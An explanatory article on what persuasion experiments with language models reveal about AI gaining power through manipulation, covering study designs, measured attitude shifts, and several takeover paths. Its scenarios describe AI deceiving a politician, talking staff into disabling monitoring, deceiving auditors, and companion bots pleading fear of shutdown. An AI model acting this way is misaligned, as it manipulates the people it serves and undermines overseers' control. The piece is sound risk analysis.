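# What measured AI persuasion effects say about AI gaining power through manipulation

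## What persuasion experiments measure and why they are cited in debates about AI takeover

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. It mostly involves large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To study it, researchers run randomised experiments in which some paid volunteers discuss, say, a tax proposal with a chatbot and others talk about something else, then compare the two groups' opinions. In such experiments, AI systems now change stated views at least as much as human persuaders do. Some people who worry about advanced AI treat this as a sign of a much larger danger, that AI could provide a path to power through manipulation. On such a path, an AI, or a person using it, gains control over important decisions mainly by influencing people.

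### Altman's prediction and the inference behind it

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. An AI that was better than people at everything would have many ways to gain power, and persuasion might not be the quickest. If it were better only at persuasion, it would still need people to do everything else, but it would be unusually good at getting their help. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes much the same scenario, in which an AI that cannot yet do things in the world by itself could talk people into doing them for it.

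The worry takes more than one form. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that contests of persuasion settle many decisions about laws, investments and elections, so a campaign or lobbying firm with the most capable AI could beat a rival with a better case. They also raise the possibility that an AI with misaligned objectives, meaning goals its developers did not intend, could sway the people who audit it. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, Altman himself described an unintended version, in which the whole world talks to one model that learns from those conversations and subtly convinces everyone of something. His interviewer, the economist Tyler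 Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade.

All these versions can draw on the same inference: because AI systems shift attitudes in experiments, they can probably also influence people whose decisions matter, and enough influence over those people could give the systems or their users power. Many experiments have directly tested whether AI systems shift attitudes. The inference depends mostly on the step from study participants to people whose decisions matter, and no single experiment tests that step.

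### Why forecasters want a stand-in

Nobody can safely test the level of persuasive ability feared in debates about AI takeover. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, super-persuasion, as an AI that could reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation. Testing such a system on volunteers would create the risk the experiment was meant to measure. Research ethics also rules out much milder tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that experimenters cannot justify causing real harm to participants, so it uses tasks in which the harm is small and only apparent.

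Evaluators of biological risk have had the same problem for longer. They cannot ask novices to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Instead, they often measure how much the AI helps with "benign proxy tasks", such as culturing low-risk bacteria (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. A driving test, for example, uses a short trip with an examiner as a proxy for how safely a person will drive over the next forty years. Proxy validity is the degree to which a change in the proxy is evidence about the thing it stands for. When a learner goes from failing to passing, the change is decent evidence of safer driving if it came from fifty hours of practice in traffic, but poor evidence if the learner merely memorised the examiner's usual route. The validity of the same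 test can therefore vary depending on what produced the change.

People who forecast AI risk also need proxies because the events they care about may be decades away. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 experts and skilled forecasters which nearer events would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with explicit rules for deciding them. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it shows power-seeking behaviour. The behaviours that count include "manipulating humans".

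A nearer question can be perfectly clear and still be useless. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, who test how well language models come up with such questions, want a question to be specific, possible to resolve, and informative about the distant outcome. They score the last quality as value of information (VOI), the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average:

VOI = H(p) − [q·H(p₁) + (1 − q)·H(p₀)]

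Here p is the forecaster's current probability for the distant event, q is the probability that the nearer question resolves yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecaster's probabilities for the distant event after a yes and after a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

The value of any persuasion result as a warning depends on how far it should move an estimate of the chance that AI gains power. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a 4% chance to some AI gaining control of a government through manipulation by 2050. The forecaster also gives a 50% chance that a new chatbot will beat the last one in a survey experiment, and would raise the 4% estimate to 4.2% if it does and lower it to 3.8% if it doesn't. A second question is whether investigators will confirm that a chatbot talked a company's staff into switching off its monitoring.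 The forecaster gives that a 10% chance, and would raise the 4% estimate to 13% if it is confirmed and lower it to 3% if it isn't. The monitoring question is more than a hundred times as informative as the survey question, even though the event is much less likely.

Treating an earlier ability as a warning of a more dangerous one requires further assumptions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists two: that a precursor ability exists and is measurable, and that it arrives well before the dangerous one. If the gap is shorter than evaluators expect, the warning comes too late. Both assumptions are hard to establish for persuasion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its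 abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

### How the experiments work

Most of the studies in this debate follow one basic plan. The version that Hackenburg and colleagues used for political attitudes goes like this:

1. The researchers recruit adults through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies.
2. Each participant rates their agreement with a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100.
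3. A computer assigns each participant at random to a persuader, which may be an AI or a human, or to a control group.
4. Participants in the persuaded groups have a text conversation of two to ten exchanges with a partner who argues for the position. The control group chats with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.
5. Everyone rates the same position again.
6. The researchers compare the average ratings of the persuaded groups with the average rating of the control group.

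Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because people answer a little differently the second time they see a question. The result also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards to read, so their comparison measures what a conversation with an AI adds to reading one-sided material. If the control group instead chats about a neutral topic, the comparison is with no persuasion at all.

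The main result that persuasion experiments usually report is the attitude shift, the difference in average stated view between the persuaded group and the control group. Suppose an experiment tests support for closing a town's high street to cars. After the conversations, average support is 61 out of 100 in the persuaded group and 52 in the control group. The attitude shift is 9 points, which researchers usually write as 9 percentage points, or 9 pp. Everyone could have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten could have moved by 90 while the rest didn't move, so a 9-point shift doesn't mean that 9% of people changed their minds.

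Some studies use other scales, such as 1 to 7, so their shifts can't be compared directly in points. Researchers instead divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers within a group. The SD is the square root of the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. For example, the answers 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 have an average of 50 and an SD of 20. In a group with that spread, a shift of 5 points is a quarter of an SD. On a 1-to-7 scale with an SD of 1.6, a shift of 0.4 points is also a quarter of an SD, so the two effects are the same size by this measure.

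The six steps above describe a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to messages or conversations, and ask them questions. A field experiment also assigns people at random but takes place in their ordinary surroundings. A city using a survey experiment to study a food-waste scheme might pay 1,000 residents to discuss it with a chatbot and then rate their support. In a field experiment, the city could have the chatbot text households on a randomly chosen half of its streets, then weigh the food-waste bins on every street a month later. The field result would include households that deleted the text without reading it, whereas hardly anyone in the survey could ignore the chatbot, because they would be paid to talk to it.

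### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the narrower category of influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A chatbot that wins over a voter with accurate figures about hospital waiting times has persuaded them. If it invents the figures, or exploits the voter's loneliness so that disagreeing feels like losing a friend, it has also manipulated them.

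Some cases of manipulation are clear, but philosophers have not settled what else counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya reasons to do what he wants and so tries charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, and making her doubt her own judgment. Some theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure, but each has trouble accounting for some of Irving's tactics. Nagging, for instance, is hard to call trickery because Tonya can see it happening. A good result does not rule out manipulation either, since someone could trick a friend into eating better.

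Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by measuring both process and outcome. They count how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, as a proxy for harm in the process. They also measure how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for harm in the outcome. They call the outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a sound argument, a manipulative cue or both. Nearly every attitude shift in this literature is ambiguous in the same way, because rating scales record that a view changed but not how. Most experiments therefore measure persuasion in the broad sense.

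The feared scenarios involve both honest persuasion and deception. An AI might use honest, excellent arguments to persuade a minister to give it more authority, then deceive the auditor who checks how it uses that authority. A large attitude shift achieved by fair means is therefore relevant to the worry about AI gaining power, but it cannot show that a system is good at deceiving people who are on their guard.

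*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a standard for acceptable influence, rather than defining manipulation. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about where opinion should end up may still agree that this is a fair way for it to change. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and assigned 4,088 people to chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and a quarter, the control group, talked about travel. On the whole, opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the polls.

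This benchmark is useful as a warning: if a model kept pushing opinion in the opposite direction from informed discussion, and the push benefited the company that built it, someone should investigate. A good match is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar directions do not imply similar mechanisms, that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, that their data are all American, and that developers should not train models to match the benchmark. The study is also limited as evidence about AI gaining power, because its models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to win, and because an AI could have a good influence on opinions about tax reform while lying to an engineer who controls its network access.

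### Five gaps between an attitude shift and power

An attitude shift in a survey experiment is a proxy for the ability to gain power through influence. Its validity depends on five gaps between the two, each of which could make the real effect larger or smaller than the measured one. Linch notes that practical and ethical constraints make it hard to elicit a model's full persuasive ability in a laboratory, and that anyone attempting a takeover would not observe those constraints.

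1. From attitude to action. Moving a slider costs nothing. Voting, spending real money or breaking a workplace rule does, and a person may sincerely change their rating without changing what they do.

2. From a moment to months. Participants usually give their second rating minutes after the conversation ends, while control over decisions may require people to stay persuaded until a vote or through a long project. On the other side, an AI that people use every day gets many more than one attempt.

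3. From assigned to voluntary conversation. Participants agreed to talk and took payment for it. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", since outside a study most people can close the window. Some people, though, seek out chatbots for advice and trust what they get.

4. From survey participants to people with authority. A minister, a bank's risk officer or an engineer guarding an AI system has expertise, colleagues, procedures and often a reason to be suspicious. There are also far fewer of them, so a persuader could study each one closely and might need to succeed only once.

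5. From influence to power. A persuader can change many minds and gain control of nothing, because rivals persuade in the other direction and institutions limit what any one decision can hand over. Who would benefit is also open. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could flow to whoever has the best access to persuasive AI, or to the companies that supply it and decide which positions it will argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

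## Stating what a path to power through manipulation would require

The idea that an AI could gain power by manipulating people covers several claims. An AI might turn the public against a law that restricts it, which would require shifting the opinions of millions of people slightly. Or it might get one engineer to hand over a password, which would require a large effect on one person for about a minute. An experiment could provide good evidence about the public campaign but almost none about the password, so anyone testing the idea has to separate these claims first.

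The table separates five paths, but an AI could combine them. For example, an AI that millions of people trust for advice could use that trust to manipulate a minister.

| Path | Who must do what | For how long | Main opposition | Quantity that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting mass opinion | Enough voters change sides to decide an election or a law | Until the vote, then again at the next one | Rival campaigns, news media, party loyalty | Change in votes across the whole population, after rivals respond |
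| Winning over a few key people | An official, executive or overseer grants access, ignores a warning or dismisses a critic | Minutes to weeks, until the decision is hard to reverse | Colleagues, procedures, other advisers | Chance that one attempt works before somebody reports one |
| Recruiting helpers | People move money, run computers or do physical work for the AI | Weeks to years | Police, banks, employers, friends, second thoughts | Number of people who complete costly tasks, and how long they continue |
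| Building dependence | Users or leaders stop checking AI advice and let it filter what they read | Years | Competing products, visible mistakes, independent sources | How often people follow bad advice that they can't easily check |
| Concentrating power in a human group or AI supplier | Officials, soldiers, staff or voters accept or assist the group's rise | Until the group no longer needs their consent | Governments, courts, rival firms and their AIs | Gap between the group's persuasive ability and its opponents' |

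Anyone arguing that one of these paths could lead to power also has to explain why the AI or its user would rely on persuasion, given whatever else the AI could do by then, and why opponents wouldn't undo the effect.

### How persuasive the AI would have to be

Much of this debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help it escape human control, win support and steer what people do. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. For persuasion, that would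 mean outdoing every campaign, church and advertiser put together, which is far harder than beating a champion debater in a text chat.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first becomes the main force improving itself, perhaps gaining any superpowers it lacked. After that, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes. By then it could probably use hacking or its own inventions to get around many of the people it would otherwise have to persuade. A low persuasion score beforehand wouldn't be very reassuring either, since an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that Grace quotes, doubts the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger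 brain but no ability to run the world.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sets a much lower bar. A superhuman persuader is meaningfully better than the best human persuaders on several important dimensions, such as an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It doesn't need to produce messages that hijack the brain. Linch places today's systems within the human range and thinks AI is reasonably likely to pass it in the near future. Linch also considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. That role is most plausible while an AI still needs people to act for it.

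That period might be short, or might never come. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argued that once AI is capable of superhuman strategic planning, manipulation is "just one tool" it might use to accumulate power. Barnes imagined a demanding test of persuasion in which people are warned that an AI may lie and fake its videos, then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them trust it over every other source for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, AI could pass this test at least a year before it could plan over long periods, but called the number very made-up.

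Linch has also come to think that superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. This change followed a report by the evaluation organisation METR on accelerating AI research, and other recent news. If automated research comes first, persuasion could still help an AI take over, but it would be less likely to be the last ability the AI needed.

Barnes judged the danger from persuasion, as distinct from misalignment, to be perhaps a tenth of the danger from the standard misalignment scenarios. But Barnes also guessed that about a quarter of those scenarios would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. A forecaster who estimates the chance that persuasion alone causes a takeover will therefore get a much lower number than one who estimates the chance that it plays a part.

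### Shifting mass opinion

Persuasion could shift power even if no AI were trying to take over. In *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo described how people might use AI to strengthen and spread their own ideologies, with tools such as personalised news feeds, persuasive chatbots, and "coaches" that study a target and advise a human on how to win them over. He thought the tools would probably improve gradually, along with defences against them, and that society would become somewhat worse at noticing and solving its problems but wouldn't go insane. He gave a 5% chance that this issue was even more important than misalignment.

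The tools in this argument don't need to be better than the best humans. One of Kokotajlo's examples is software that makes a group's messages replicate 10% more. If that advantage compounded with every round of sharing, after 25 rounds the messages would have spread almost eleven times as far as without the software (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). But if a rival group got the same software two rounds later, the first group's lead would stay at 1.1², or 21%. Real audiences are also finite, and many people ignore the messages that reach them.

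The outcome therefore depends heavily on who has the tools. Kokotajlo expected uneven access because bigger ideologies have more money and data. He predicted a rapid shift to fewer, more powerful ideologies. A year later Barnes was more doubtful about mass persuasion, at least through brief contact. Barnes reasoned that if short exposures could be highly persuasive, more Americans would have changed parties. Only about 5% switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

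An AI would gain power from such a campaign only if it had chosen the message or if the people who controlled the tools relied on the AI.

### Winning over a few key people

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a politician's AI assistant falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the assistant's warning about an infrastructure bill, and their state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. A think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails seem to support the claim about the adviser, but both come partly from AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the assistant gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

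The assistant succeeds mostly because it has usually been right and controls much of what the politician reads, not because it is eloquent. A study of short chats with strangers would not measure the effect of that track record or that control. The scenario also assumes AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. Such an AI would have options besides persuasion, but it might still prefer to persuade the politician, who has legal authority it lacks and whose genuine signature would attract less attention than a forged one.

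Politicians have always had advisers with slanted views, and democracies have survived them. An AI adviser would be more dangerous if it replaced many of the people who might have contradicted it, or if events moved too fast for the politician to follow the arguments.

Leaders of AI companies would be obvious targets too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that controlling a leading AI company would give any power-seeking entity vast leverage. Its author has since become a bit more sceptical that AI will soon out-persuade every human, because persuading others has long helped people reproduce, so evolution has had a long time to improve the skill. Barnes also argued that people have evolved to resist manipulation, so an untrusted stranger shouldn't have easy ways to control them. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that quick tricks would work, but they apply less to an assistant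 that has given someone good advice every day for two years.

When there are only a few targets, the average effect matters less than the chance of a single success. Suppose each approach independently has a 2% chance of working. An AI that approached 100 people would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). But if each approach also has a 10% chance of ending in a report that stops the whole campaign, the chance that a success comes first is at most 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, however many people the AI tries. Halving the success rate or doubling the reporting rate would lower that limit to about 9%. To estimate the chance of success, an evaluation therefore has to measure how often people report an approach as well as how often they give in.

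### Recruiting people to act on an AI's behalf

An AI without a body or a bank account could ask people to rent computers, open accounts or carry equipment. Human con artists and cult leaders already get people to make sacrifices, so human-level skill at manipulation might be enough if an AI could use it cheaply on many people. Kokotajlo imagined a self-spreading program that was nearly as good as a person at tricking people into helping, but much cheaper, and that gained computing power and data as it spread.

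Some people have already acted on a chatbot's supposed interests. Barnes described users of Replika, a companion app, who urged others to close the app when they weren't using it because their chatbot had said it suffered when left alone. Closing an app carries no risk, but someone who moves stolen money or hides a server for an AI risks prison, and a frightened helper may go to the police.

An AI with money might not have to persuade its helpers of much, since a courier can deliver a parcel without believing in the cause. Linch excludes simply paying people from the definition of persuasion. Without that exclusion, a test of how many people will run errands for an AI may measure how much it can pay rather than how well it persuades. Persuasion would matter most for work that requires secrecy, personal risk or loyalty, which are hard to buy from strangers.

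### Building dependence on AI advice

Friends and partners probably influence people much more than adverts do, but no campaign can give every voter a close friend. Barnes saw this shortage of personal attention as the main limit on existing persuasion, and AI could remove it. In one scenario, a person can talk to a tailored AI companion as much as they like, and after some months there is about a 50% chance that they have formed an emotional bond with it. If they have, the companion affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its maker controls which opinions it expresses.

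In another scenario, an assistant is reliably right about things the user can check, so the user starts to trust it about things they can't, and lets it summarise the news for them. Barnes gave each scenario a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before long-term AI planning does, twice the figure for the more demanding test. Neither scenario requires an AI more persuasive than any human, or a single conversation that changes someone permanently, because the user only has to come back before the effect wears off.

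People could also lose power through dependence without anyone manipulating them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI becomes more competitive than people at work and decision-making, organisations that insist on keeping people involved lose out to those that don't. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. In the simplest case, a company replaces its managers because the AI is cheaper, and a persuasion test would detect nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from the change to use their growing wealth to persuade the public and shape policy in favour of more of it.

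### Helping a group or an AI supplier concentrate power

A persuader can gain a lot of power without misleading anyone. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to make it good for them and show them the evidence. Its main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried blame and almost no formal authority. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and arranged swaps that gave senators the assignments they wanted. He also found out who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they came to depend on his favours.

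An AI could track the wants of far more people than a human can, and find far more trades. Honest deal-making therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and any ability to deceive would add to that. Binder expects even the lower bound to be well beyond human ability for sufficiently intelligent models. Most survey experiments can't measure this kind of persuasion, because they test arguments about public policy and offer participants nothing in return for agreeing.

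Companies can each benefit from accepting a deal with an AI, yet all end up worse off when many accept. In a made-up example, an AI offers each of 1,000 companies a deal worth £10,000, and each accepted deal gives the AI enough extra power to cost every company £50. A company that accepts is £9,950 better off than if it had refused, whatever the others do. But if they all accept, each gains £10,000 and loses £50,000. Showing the companies this arithmetic wouldn't help much unless they could agree to refuse together.

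Binder's argument explains why people would accept the deals more convincingly than it explains how the AI would get started. Johnson held an office that put him at the centre of the Senate's business. An AI would first need something to trade, such as expert advice, and people willing to tell it what they wanted. Millions of people already tell chatbots about their problems, but the company running the chatbot decides what it may do with that information, so for now the company is in a better position than the AI to do what Johnson did.

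A human group could use AI to take power in other ways that may require less persuasion than past coups did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI abilities that would help in a coup. Past coup leaders had to get soldiers and officials to go along. Linch counts this as a persuasion problem when, for instance, each general has to believe that all the others support the coup. If loyal machines did the work of soldiers and officials, the leaders would have fewer people to convince.

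nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes involving an AI company's leader come to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past a government able to stop it. For an AI supplier, then, the people most worth persuading may be regulators and ministers. The public could still be useful for putting pressure on them. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, companies facing new rules use companion chatbots to win sympathy from their users, who hear that their companion is afraid of being modified or shut down.

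### What rival persuaders and rival AIs would do

Most experiments measure one persuader with nobody arguing back. In an election, both sides can buy the same model, and if each moved voters equally, the net effect would be close to zero. Any lasting advantage must come from something the other side can't copy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human writing speed and message length only tied with coached debaters, so much of the lead it had without those limits came from producing more information faster. Rivals can get the same speed and volume by buying the model, but they can't easily get years of private conversations with the people they want to persuade, or those people's trust.

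Competition might improve public debate, since the AI on the side that is right would have more good arguments to find. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of the internet didn't seem to have had that effect, though well-designed rules of debate might achieve it on some subjects. Binder considers a personal "guardian-angel" AI that would compare competing offers and negotiate for its user. However, a more capable AI could find better deals and use the proceeds to extend its lead until one system dominated.

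Private persuasion is harder to counter than public persuasion, because a campaign can see and answer its opponent's advert, but nobody else knows what an assistant told a minister in private. A rival AI would need both access to the conversation and a reason to expose a lie. Even if it did expose the lie, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs*, the minister might stop trusting both systems, side with the one they prefer, or dismiss the lie as a typical AI mistake. A minister who stopped using AI altogether would be safe from its lies but might be at a disadvantage to colleagues who kept using it.

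Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests that severely misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries could work together against both governments, even if their goals differed. Cotra also expects that if AI propaganda could persuade people of virtually anything, they might need another AI to filter information before it reached them. The filter could stop a hostile campaign, but its users would depend on it and have few independent ways to notice if it misled them.

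## Reading the headline number of a survey experiment

Two papers published on 4 December 2025 are among the most prominent sources of figures on AI persuasion. The one in *Science* reports that the leading models of the time shifted British opinion on policy questions by about 9 to 12 points. The one in *Nature* covers elections in three countries and an American ballot measure, and reports shifts from under 2 points to more than 10. Before using either paper's figures as evidence about voters or officials, a reader has to know whose opinions shifted, where those opinions started, and under what conditions they shifted.

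### The largest experiment so far

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political statements. It gives a total of 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once. There were 42,357 different people, all UK adults recruited through Prolific.

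One of the statements was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants used three sliders to rate whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences, and they wrote down their reasons. An AI instructed not to reveal its aim then argued for the policy, and participants rated it again. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a subject such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted 7 exchanges and 9 minutes on average.

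In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 8.6 points relative to the control group, Grok-3 by about 9, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8. All four are now well behind the best available models. The smallest model in the first experiment shifted attitudes by only 1.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. GPT-4o's message shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.94. GPT-4.5's message shifted them by 6.9, and a conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%. Either way, the message alone produced about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion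 using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That study was smaller, and a gain of 3 points is easy to miss in a small sample.

### What made the models more persuasive

The experiments varied several factors at once, so Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how much each one added.

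| Change | Compared with | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | The trend across all models | 1.59 |
| Newer training by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, on open models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| Reward model, on leading commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | The same open models without it | 0.26 (not significant) |
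| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | No personal information | 0.43 |

The effect of scale is logarithmic. If one model is trained with C₁ units of computing power and another with C₂, the expected gain is:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. Among the commercial models alone, the relationship with scale was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because each company trains its models differently after the initial stage. Model size is thus one of the weaker factors on which to base a forecast of growing persuasiveness.

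The reward model is the clearest example of training an AI specifically to persuade. It is a second AI that predicts which reply will change a person's mind most, and it worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with each participant's ratings before and after.
2. They cut every conversation into partial ones: the first exchange, the first two exchanges, and so on.
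3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the participant's attitude would have moved by the end. To stop it from fitting accidents in the data, they also had it predict other things, such as the participant's next message.
4. In a new conversation, the persuading AI wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment.
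5. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method can be added to an existing model without changing the model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The commercial models gained less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. This result both eases and adds to the worry that persuasive AI will concentrate power. A group without access to the best models could catch up with a modest amount of work, but so could a group that wanted to get around the safeguards on commercial models.

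Personalisation added less than 1 point under every method tested. At most, the AI knew the participant's initial rating, their stated reasons and a few facts such as age, education and party. This is good evidence that a short profile doesn't make an AI much more persuasive, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's email for two years.

### More claims, less accuracy

The instruction to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts with a long period of listening. Both may still work well for human campaigners, who might come across as more sincere.

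Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in a conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, so a model told to use evidence might also have persuaded people by sounding more expert.

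A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate. But most of the changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use evidence lowered the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Further training on successful conversations improved accuracy by almost 5 points but did not make the models reliably more persuasive.

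The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective settings. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, and found an average shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made about seven inaccurate claims in a typical conversation of this kind (30% of 22.5 claims), compared with about one across all conditions (16% of 5.6).

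In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of both papers, offers the explanation that a model pressed to keep producing evidence runs out of accurate evidence and starts making things up. On this account, the falsehoods are a by-product and don't themselves make the model persuasive. One result that supports this is that a large Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it that it was free to fabricate evidence than when they told it to use real evidence.

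That doesn't show that lying is useless to an AI. Permission to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the two models being compared behaved almost alike. Also, either side of a question like net zero can find plenty of true things to say, but an AI trying to convince an auditor that it hadn't copied a password might have no true evidence to offer.

### Shifts during real elections

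*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the *Nature* paper by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested views that people hold more firmly. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the American experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them, and rated their preference again. The chatbot was told to be respectful and stick to facts. The researchers later ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

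The size of the effect depended heavily on the contest. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports these results:

- Among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.
- Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points.

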